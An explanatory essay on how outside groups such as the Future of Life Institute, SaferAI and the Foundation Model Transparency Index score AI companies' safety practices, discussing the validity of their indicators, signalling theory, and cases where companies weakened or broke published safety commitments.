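# Measuring AI companies' safety practices from outside: methods and validity

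## What outside assessors try to measure and what they cannot see

Since 2023, several research groups and non-profit organisations have scored AI companies on safety and openness. An AI company here is an organisation that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Those who grade safety want to know about a company's safety practices, meaning what it actually does to find, reduce and control the risks of its models, as distinct from what it says or promises. Their work is outside assessment, done without privileged access to the companies. They read safety frameworks (a company's published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks) and system cards (the reports on capabilities, tests and safeguards that companies publish with a new model). Some also use news reports and send the companies questionnaires, which the companies may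 ignore. Regulators, investors and forecasters can use the resulting scores, and few of them have better access to information about the companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the broadest of these assessments. Seven independent experts grade nine companies from A to F on evidence gathered under 37 indicators, or scored items, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws. In the Summer 2026 edition, the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely publish this information. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The institute instead examines how companies assess the cybersecurity risks connected with their models. This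 does not show whether the weights are secure, because a company may carefully test whether its model can break into networks and still keep the weights on a poorly protected server.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, so its staff struggle to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. The staff cannot verify individual claims either, so they have to assume that official reports are truthful.

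### Promise, practice, disclosure and result

A single grade may mix a company's promises, practices, disclosures and results. For weight security, the promise is to restrict access to the weights, the practice is which people and machines can actually copy them, the disclosure is what the company tells the public about either, and the result is whether anyone has stolen them. A company can fail to keep its promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. Results can also mislead, since a company with weak security may go years without a theft if nobody capable has tried.

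The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their promises, actions, disclosure and results. Its safety frameworks domain covers published policies, which are mostly promises, while its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out. Information sharing is largely disclosure, and current harms is mainly results, such as safety benchmark scores and publicly reported incidents. The institute then averages the domains into a single composite score. Meta's overall D+ includes a C- for safety frameworks, a D- for current harms and an F for preparation against existential risk. A reader who sees only the D+ cannot tell whether Meta promises too little or does too little.

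Assessors who score different things can also rank companies differently. Stelling and her co-authors, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, score only the published frameworks, and they give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch by himself, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and her co-authors attribute the gap to their focus on explicit commitments, since other assessors also count things such as safety research and system cards. If they are right, the two results do not contradict each other, but neither is a definitive safety score for Meta.

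### How a public score can reverse the true order

Suppose an assessor has a list of ten safety measures and gives a company one point for each measure it has public evidence for. Careful companies have eight of the ten measures in place, and careless companies have four. Open companies publish evidence for three quarters of the measures they have in place, and silent companies publish evidence for a quarter. The numbers are invented, and the cells show the public score.

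| | Open company | Silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice (8 of 10 measures) | 6 | 2 |
| Bad practice (4 of 10 measures) | 3 | 1 |

The silent company with good practice gets 2 points and the open company with bad practice gets 3, although the silent company has twice as many measures in place. The public score is *p* × *d*, where *p* is the number of measures in place and *d* is the share of them that the company documents. A company with twice as many measures as its rival therefore scores lower if the rival documents more than twice as large a share, and in this example the rival documents three times as large a share. This assumes that companies report honestly. If the open company falsely claims one more measure and nobody can check, its score rises to 4.

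How often this happens depends on whether careful companies also tend to be open. If they do, most companies fall in the top left and bottom right cells, and the ranking is roughly right. There is some reason to think the link is weak. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than those that sell to consumers, and companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. Disclosure therefore depends partly on who a company's customers are and how much effort it puts into reporting, which may have nothing to do with safety. Openness and good practice could still be related.

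Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices might score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents, and that outsiders cannot tell when this has happened without independent auditing. They argue that a low score is still a fair verdict on the framework, because they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly anyway. This seems sound as a demand for accountability, but it is less help to someone who wants to know how likely a company is to have its weights stolen next year, since that depends on the company's actual practices.

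### Six things that outsiders mostly cannot see

Companies have the most respectable reason for secrecy when it comes to weight security, since a full account of their defences would also help an attacker. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises made from 2023 on. The average score on the promise to protect weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the search did not find sufficient public evidence, and Wang and colleagues say that security concerns may explain silence about weights and about programmes to detect insider threats. They add that companies could probably tell the public somewhat more without weakening their security. This is plausible, since a company can name the firm that tested its defences without revealing how they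 work.

Outside assessors miss how companies use models internally before release because system cards usually come out with a product. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment, but a framework describes an approach rather than what staff did with a given model in a given month. The Future of Life Institute included three questions about internal deployment in its 2026 company survey, but four of the nine companies did not return it.

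The amount of computing power and staff time a company gives to safety would be a good guide to its priorities. Publishing those figures would also show competitors how the company spends its money, and Wan and colleagues found training compute to be among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Even published figures would be hard to compare. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two companies could report giving the same share of resources to "safety" while doing quite different work.

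Assessors also try to find out who can veto a release. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Even if the rules were clear, outsiders would not know whether staff would dare to use a veto. They also could not count the vetoes used, because the public does not see the releases that were blocked.

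A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't. It leaves no injured party outside the company who might complain or sue, and the company has little to gain by disclosing it. An assessor who counts publicly reported incidents may even mark down a company that discloses five near misses, but not one that never noticed its own. According to Wang and colleagues, companies also sometimes lack the authority to publish information they have shared with governments or each other.

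Safety culture is the hardest of the six to assess, because even the company's own managers may not see it clearly. It consists of the habits that determine whether a worried engineer speaks up and whether anyone listens. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture. Its staff look at whistleblowing rules and at how companies have treated people who complained. The institute calls Meta's written policy reasonable, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

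### Proxies, reliability and validity

A whistleblowing policy used in this way is a proxy, an observable stand-in for a practice that outsiders cannot observe. Whether an indicator is a proxy depends on the question. An assessor who asks whether the company has published a whistleblowing policy can check that directly. The policy becomes a proxy, and perhaps a poor one, when the question is whether employees can object without losing their jobs.

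Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when assessors, occasions or reasonable choices of method change. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is said to measure. Assessors can do a good deal to improve reliability. Wang and colleagues use yes-or-no indicators partly to leave less room for personal judgement, and Stelling and colleagues had two further researchers review every first score. Neither step reveals what companies leave undisclosed. If two assessors search the same website for an account of how a company secures its model weights and find none, both will give it a zero. That score is a valid measure of the company's disclosure but close to worthless as a measure of how well it protects the weights.

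Wan and colleagues had an easier task with their transparency index because they set out to measure disclosure, which is public by nature. Readers go wrong when they treat the index score as a measure of safety.

### Two meanings of "outside"

In "outside assessment", "outside" means that the assessor lacks access to the company. Forecasters use the word in another sense, which goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Taking the outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself. The two senses are independent. An employee with full access can take the outside view of her own company's plans, and an assessor with no access takes the inside view when he predicts what a company will do from the details of its framework.

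Stelling and colleagues list twelve companies that published the safety framework they had promised in connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul, and six that promised one but did not publish it. A forecaster taking the outside view would start from these counts, which give a company that made the promise about a two in three chance of having kept it, and only then consider the company's own circumstances.

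Outsiders' access to AI companies is changing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* notes that OpenAI has announced at least some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work within the company. Such people could see some of the six hidden things, but the public would benefit only from what these outsiders are allowed to publish.

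### The main assessments

Five assessments supply most of the evidence on how well grading from outside works.

| Assessment | Who runs it | What it covers | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with an independent panel | Nine companies, 37 indicators, from frameworks to incidents | Summer 2026 (July 2026) |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI, a non-profit | Published safety frameworks; twelve companies and 65 criteria in Stelling and colleagues | Ratings updated July 2026 |
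| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT | Disclosure about main models; 13 companies | Third edition, December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Company actions against catastrophic risk | September 2025; no longer maintained |
| White House commitments study | Wang and colleagues | Public evidence on eight promises; 16 companies, 30 indicators | Single study, 2025; evidence to end of 2024 |

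In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's homepage still listed the summer edition. The institute published its previous winter edition in December 2025, so the next edition may be close. In mid-October, the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition of the transparency index as current.

The five assessments are less independent than they appear. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel does the scoring. It also uses Stein-Perlman's record of the companies' safety research. The White House study follows the method of the first transparency index and shares two authors with the latest one. When these assessments agree about a company, part of the agreement may come from shared indicators and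 documents, so a forecaster should give it rather less weight than agreement among five independent assessments.

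## Deciding what to score

The five assessments overlap in their sources but grade different things. Stelling and colleagues grade one document per company, while the Future of Life Institute grades nearly everything its staff can find out. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that grades models instead of companies, comparing how they behave when they carry out tasks on their own. Models with freely downloadable weights did worst. A company's models could do well on that tracker even if the company guarded their weights badly.

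METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what the published frameworks have in common, such as plans for when to test a model, but doesn't grade them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thus avoids any argument about how to weight the elements, but readers have to work out for themselves which framework is better.

If an assessor grades only a company's safety framework, others can check the scores by reading the same document. Frameworks are also becoming legally important. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. But frameworks consist mostly of promises, and the Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice. It finds that reassuring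 messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how these companies behave commercially and what laws they support.

A broader assessment can cover companies' conduct. In 2026, the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, which an assessor could learn little about from a framework alone. But the assessor then has to add together more dissimilar things. They have to decide how many points a good whistleblowing policy is worth compared with a thorough test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and there is no accepted way to do this.

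### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI began with the broad approach for its first ratings, in 2024. Its staff read all the public documents they could find, including system cards and research papers, and graded companies out of five. A company needed more than four for "strong" risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reports that every company was still far from that.

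Stelling and colleagues then dropped everything except the frameworks and give three reasons. A framework commits a company to continuing practices, whereas a system card may only record what staff did once, for one model. Companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting every document could favour larger companies. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company, so they are hard to score consistently.

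This approach can leave out relevant evidence, as the researchers' own example shows. A 2022 Anthropic paper described open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave but have no fixed list of things to look for. If Anthropic's current framework does not mention the practice, the researchers give no credit for it, because they cannot tell whether the company still does it or tried it once and stopped. This is reasonable in a study of commitments, but a forecaster interested in what Anthropic does would probably want to count the 2022 paper as weak evidence.

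The study has 65 criteria, which serve as its indicators. They come from a risk management scheme that Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder and one of the study's authors, had developed with others from methods used in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- identifying risks, including ones nobody has listed yet
- analysing risks, which includes setting the level of risk that the company will accept
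- treating risks, for instance by securing the weights or blocking dangerous requests
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decisions

The researchers score twelve companies on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores. They publish each score with the passages that support it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, for a total of more than 100,000 words.

Each score takes one of seven values: 0% if the company's framework does not mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one, 75% for a good one, 90% for an excellent one and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One criterion is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A company could do this by giving a number of deaths for biological risks or a sum of economic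 damage for cyberattacks, or by describing a scenario. All twelve companies score below 25% on this criterion, often because they use words like "severe" without any way to measure severity.

The researchers weight the criteria within each dimension by how important they consider them, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic, for example, scores 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions, for a total of 34%.

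| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Median of the twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best provision on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The median score of 18% lies between "barely acknowledged" and "partially addressed". The bottom row describes a hypothetical company that has copied the best provision any of the twelve offers on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The difference is largest in governance, where Anthropic scores 75% for having an executive responsible for risk and the median company scores zero.

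These percentages depend heavily on the list of criteria. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge gave Amazon 58% in an earlier rapid review of company safety policies, while Stelling and colleagues give it 18%. The lower score does not necessarily mean that Amazon got worse, because the two groups read different documents and applied different standards. The SaferAI criteria are deliberately more demanding than any current industry practice. The percentages are more useful for comparing companies within one study than for measuring how safe any of them is.

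### Presence, quality and execution

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can score well for defining the capability level at which it will add safeguards, even if it sets that level so high that it releases a dangerous model without them. It can also promise an outside audit, then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. To detect either case, the researchers would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

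The scores also don't capture whether a company keeps its promises, and xAI's case shows how easily a company can change them. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds.

The scale's description of the 100% level encourages readers to forget this, because it includes the phrase "Implementation is exemplary", although a framework cannot show how well a company implements anything. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a report on SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, accordingly described 100% as exemplary implementation of safety measures. It would be more accurate to say that a company scoring 100% has promised the measures in exemplary detail.

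The researchers concede that people could reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and they publish their reasons so that readers can reach other conclusions.

A grade also goes out of date when the company changes the document it applies to. The 34% applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the framework in February 2026, arguing mainly that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a page the company has updated since 2023, lists further versions from April and May 2026. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so they are a better starting point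 for a current grade, while the study is a record of the 2025 frameworks.

### Stein-Perlman's scorecard and its critics

Stein-Perlman took the broad approach about as far as one person can. For AI Lab Watch, the website he launched in 2024, he listed actions companies should take to make AI safer, gave each one points based on how important he thought it was, and looked up which companies had taken it. He did this without funding, and later announced in the site's newsletter that he had redone the content from scratch.

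Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticised the first version. He thought it gave too much weight to loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes its developers' control and acts against them. The site's stated subject was extreme risks in general, and Hendrycks wanted this narrower focus stated openly. In the training category, a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) as for red teaming, even if it did not use those methods on the models it sold. He suspected that the same research also earned points in two other categories, which would have tripled its weight.

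Hendrycks also objected to giving many points for voluntary commitments, since companies can easily break them. Yet he was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% for risk assessment, partly because it had promised to assess risks when it signed the White House commitments. These views are hard to reconcile, because if companies can easily break a commitment, signing one is poor evidence that Microsoft assesses its models. Hendrycks believed that the companies were doing some of this work, which may well be true, but an outside assessor needs evidence to cite.

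The security scores looked backwards to him. He would have expected the big technology companies, which have spent years protecting their data centres, to score higher than younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a sensible starting assumption, but experience in protecting customers' data may not carry over to model weights, and hardly any company publishes enough to settle the matter.

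Stein-Perlman told Hendrycks that he had some factual disagreements with his comments, but did not say what they were at the time. Hendrycks also said the site penalised companies that release their weights, although releasing weights is not clearly bad at present. One of the project's advisers first thought he was wrong and then agreed with him. A company could meet the opening requirement on deployment by assessing the risks well, but the detailed requirements demanded specific countermeasures whether or not its models were dangerous enough to need them. Stein-Perlman suggested a fix for criteria of this sort. For example, a company could meet the requirement to check who its customers are either by doing so or by showing that it was ready to start once its models became risky enough. The adviser pointed out that companies might then get points just for saying they would do something.

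Any assessor who insists on a specific measure will mark down companies that have a good reason to do without it, but accepting a plan instead rewards companies that are good at writing plans. The adviser thought that, for security at least, only a demonstration should count.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great" about his numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many of them, he replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers added that they help readers find where companies differ most. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. A score of 37% means that a company earned 37% of the points that Stein-Perlman had assigned by his own judgement. It does not mean that the company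 has removed 37% of the risk, and even the highest-scoring company could still be running risks that most people would find unacceptable.

### A label wider than its indicators

Hendrycks's complaint that the site covered a narrower subject than it claimed closely resembles a criticism of the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten developers in 2023 on 100 yes-or-no questions about each one's main model. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), a response from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open models, argues that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Its four authors disclose that they were not neutral, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models, or belonged to institutions that had.

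Researchers usually call a model transparent if they can obtain its weights, its training data and the procedures for evaluating it. By EleutherAI's count, access to the weights and data was worth 3 of the index's 100 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48%, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. The critics say an index built from the research community's perspective would have given GPT-4 a zero. Both scores could be correct, because the two indexes would measure different things.

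BLOOM-Z lost points on over ten questions that did not apply to it. One was about what fraction of a model's applications belonged to each market sector. A company that runs a model on its own servers can estimate this, but a project that lets people download the model has no way to know. Developers also lost a point if they did not disclose government inquiries about their model, even if they had never received any.

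Every question in the index counted equally, but a subject with more questions carried more weight. One question was whether outsiders could query the training data, and another was whether they could access it directly. EleutherAI regards these as two levels of a single answer, so the index counted the subject twice, and readers could not see that anyone had decided to give it extra weight.

The critics also called the index mostly "pay-to-win", because a company could hire people to write a document for each item without changing anything else. Wan and colleagues later found that companies that prepared their own reports scored higher. This is consistent with the criticism but does not prove it, since companies with more to disclose may also be more willing to write a report.

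EleutherAI's own idea of transparency is narrow, too. A customer may care more about what a company does with her data than about whether scientists can reproduce the model, and many of the index's questions suit her well. The main problem is that the score is labelled "transparency", which would mislead someone who wants to know whether outsiders can examine a model.

Later editions addressed some of these objections. The second edition, in 2024, kept the 100 questions but asked developers to submit reports on themselves. This makes assessors less likely to overlook a published paper, as BLOOM-Z's defenders said had happened to it. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues added questions on how companies acquire data, use customers' data and monitor their models. They also scored only companies, so research projects no longer faced questions about customers. The index kept its name, but its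 average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and some of that fall may come from the new questions rather than from greater secrecy.

### From a phrase to an indicator

An assessor who has decided what to measure and named it accurately still has to turn vague language into questions that have answers. The White House commitments that Wang and colleagues checked include a promise to empower trust and safety teams. These teams deal with abuse of a product, for example by finding accounts that use a chatbot to write scam messages. Nobody can look up whether a company has "empowered" such a team. The following invented example shows one way to make the promise checkable.

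The assessor starts with the harm that an empowered team would prevent. Suppose that harm is the release of a product against the warnings of the company's own abuse specialists. "Empower" could mean giving the team a bigger budget, more staff or regular meetings with the chief executive, but the power to delay a release matters most for preventing this harm.

She then asks what public trace such a power would leave. The most likely trace is a written policy. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* (2026) sets out useful rules for judging one. His index grades how much influence people affected by AI have over how companies build and use it. He gives full credit only if a document identifies who decides and about what, describes the process and records the outcomes. He gives no credit for a press release without these details.

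The assessor next adds a date to the question and decides how to score borderline cases. If the policy says that managers "may consult" the team, the answer is no. If the chief executive can overrule the team, the assessor has to choose an answer, and she should write it down before she looks at any company. The table shows how the question might develop.

| Version of the indicator | Would two assessors agree? | How a company could pass without giving the team more power |
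|---|---|---|
| The company empowers its trust and safety team | Probably not | Say so |
| The company has a trust and safety team | Usually | Rename an existing team |
| The company publishes the size of the team | Yes | Count part-time staff and contractors |
| A policy published by 1 June requires the team's approval before each public release of a new model | Nearly always | Appoint a head who approves everything |

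The last version is much easier to assess than the first, but it covers only a small part of the original promise. A two-person team that has never refused anything would pass. A large, respected team would fail if its influence depended on the chief executive's trust rather than a rule, and so would a team whose veto appears only in an internal handbook. The assessor could add questions about staff numbers and releases the team has delayed, but she would then have three indicators for one promise. Unless she reduced the weight of each, she would repeat the double counting that EleutherAI complained about.

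### Testing an indicator before using it

Assessors should tie each indicator to a risk they have stated. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for responding to its survey. A response is some evidence of openness, but it does not make theft of model weights or a biological attack less likely. It therefore belongs in a score for information sharing, where the institute puts it, not in one for risk control.

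The assessor should also be able to observe the indicator for every company she scores. The question about market sectors does not meet this requirement, because the developer of a downloadable model cannot answer it, however transparent that developer is. She can find such problems early by trying each question on the two most dissimilar companies on her list.

Two people who score the same companies separately should reach the same answers. Researchers can test this by comparing the scores before the two scorers discuss them. Mushkani has two people score a sample for each release of his index and reports how often they agree. Stelling and colleagues had reviewers go over existing scores until disagreements were minimal. This probably improved the scores, but it does not show how often an independent second scorer would have disagreed with the first.

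Finally, an indicator should be hard to satisfy with words alone. The Future of Life Institute counts whether companies have endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, but signing takes little effort if nobody holds the company to it. Testing by outsiders before a release is harder to fake, since the company must give its model to people who may find something wrong with it. But a company could still give the testers only three days and a restricted version of the model, so the institute asks companies six questions about outside testing in its survey. It can compare only the companies that reply.

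## Public signs of hidden conduct and how far each can be trusted

A careless company can claim to take safety seriously as easily as a careful one, so outsiders need to know which of a company's words and actions to rely on. Economists and biologists study this problem using signalling theory, which Rosenstock (2023) applies to AI companies in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. She counts anything visible that a company does as a possible signal, even if the company didn't intend it as one. Outsiders can learn something from a public commitment only if companies that make it also tend to behave well. This depends on how easily a company can send the signal without behaving well, which she calls the signal's fakeability.

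A sign separates careful companies from careless ones only if it would cost the careless more than they would gain from it. Let *B* be what a company gains when outsiders believe it is careful, *c* what the sign costs a careful company, and *k* what it costs a careless one. The condition is:

*c* < *B* < *k*

If *B* is greater than *k*, careless companies produce the sign too. If *c* is greater than *B*, even careful companies don't bother.

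Suppose a government contract would bring a company $10 million in profit, and the government will buy only from a company it believes is careful. Letting outsiders test a new model costs a careful company $4 million, mostly because testing delays the release by two weeks. It would cost a careless company $15 million, because that company would have to fix the many faults the testers find. Only the careful company agrees to the tests, since only its costs are lower than the profit from the contract. A written pledge to be careful costs either company perhaps $100,000 in staff time, so both publish one, and the pledge doesn't help the government tell them apart.

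A large enough penalty for breaking the pledge would help, but SB 53's maximum fine is only $1 million. If a careless company thinks regulators have a 30% chance of catching it, the pledge costs it $100,000 plus an expected $300,000, far below $10 million. The fine would have to exceed $33 million to deter it. Damage to the company's reputation could make up the difference, but outsiders can only guess how much a company fears that. A rich careless company may also be able to afford a sign that a small careful one cannot, and such a sign would mostly indicate wealth.

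*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to governments and companies that want others to believe their intentions about AI. It describes four kinds of costly signal:

- tying hands, where the sender makes a public commitment that it will pay a price for breaking, such as a promise to test its models
- sunk costs, which the sender pays at the outset, for instance by building test facilities
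- instalment costs, which the sender goes on paying in future, for instance by letting others keep verifying what its systems do
- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the outset but can recover later depending on how it acts, as with investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret

CSET cautions that signals are noisy and that companies may think about signaling costs differently from governments. Most of the signals AI companies have offered so far are commitments meant to tie their own hands. These are only as reliable as they are hard to undo, and a company can usually rewrite a commitment it wrote itself.

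### Published promises

Promises can influence practice because staff plan around them. Anthropic says its safety framework led it to build better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The framework required stronger safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the company activated them in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, but outsiders can partly check the safeguards by trying to get dangerous answers out of the model.

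The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that on 14 May 2025 the company removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model would add little to it. This may be right, but an assessor who checks only whether Anthropic meets its current standard would miss the change.

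In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. It argues that other developers' conduct matters too, and it also gives several practical reasons. It had expected capability thresholds to be clear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. Governments have also done less than Anthropic hoped, and it believes it may be unable to meet the highest security standards without their help.

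Version 3.0 describes only two situations in which Anthropic commits to delaying development or deployment because of where its competitors stand. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

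The old pledge was weaker than it looked. GovAI points to a footnote that originally let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. GovAI's writers already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a pledge it would not follow. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, thezvi reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some conclude that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless.

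That conclusion goes too far, but forecasters can learn something from the episode about what a company loses by breaking a promise. Anthropic must have expected criticism, and it judged that keeping the pledge would be worse. A company with a similar pledge and a weaker reputation for safety would presumably have less to lose by breaking it.

OpenAI loosened its own framework in April 2025 by reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute say that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta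 has retreated from its own. According to one reviewer, all the developers reason that a company need not apply its rules strictly if its competitors lack similar ones.

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each proposal depends on several companies in several countries stopping at once, and that none defines what would trigger the pause or end it. A company can therefore endorse a pause while giving up almost nothing until its competitors agree.

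OpenAI's best-known broken promise was about computing power. In July 2023, it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to that amount. Senior managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

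One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. If the *New Yorker* figure refers to the same total, OpenAI was on schedule under the last reading until it closed the team. The vague wording made the promise easy to give, because even if the team had survived, an outsider could not have proved a breach of that last version before mid-2027.

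AI companies have withdrawn or weakened several promises. Insiders say OpenAI never kept another, and xAI released Grok 4 without the system card it had promised. The companies have kept other promises, such as Anthropic's safeguards against weapons. An assessor should give more credit to promises with a date, a number and a penalty. The law may supply some of the penalties. In 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit the requirements of California and the European Union, while its practices that go beyond the law remain in its voluntary framework.

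### System cards and outside testing

A company that publishes detailed test results on the day it launches a model almost certainly ran the tests before the launch. A system card published at launch is therefore better evidence of testing than one that appears weeks later, and the company may have to delay a finished product to produce it. OpenAI has said it will publish reports on both capabilities and safeguards with each new model. But The Decoder also mentions reports that the company has greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and a card can be on time because the company did less testing.

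DGI's *The Deferral Trap* describes the 244-page system card that Anthropic published on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. It gave up sales to everyone else, which a careless company would have been reluctant to do. However, the card also advertised Anthropic's technical lead, and the company began selling a version with added safeguards in June. Holding a model back for about two months is a costly signal, but less costly than never releasing it.

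Anthropic has also promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. CSET would call this an instalment cost. A missed report would be easy to notice, but publication alone would not show that a report's claims are accurate.

Outside testing tells the public more when the testers are independent and free to publish what they find. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute began asking companies about their financial and other ties to their testers. It found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay testers, and that other companies disclose little about their testers' independence or freedom to publish. A paid tester can be honest but still has a reason to be lenient if they hope for another contract.

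The timing of outside tests can also mislead. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company, so any danger from internal use had gone largely unexamined. OpenAI drew criticism for this answer, but no other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and their practice may be no better.

Anthropic's framework describes a more demanding kind of outside review. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the company's risk report and may publish criticism as long as it reveals no confidential information. A careless company would have good reason to avoid such a review. But the framework requires one only in certain circumstances, which GovAI calls narrow. When Anthropic adopted the framework, it said its current models did not yet need a review, although it was already running trials.

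### Safety research, staff and departures

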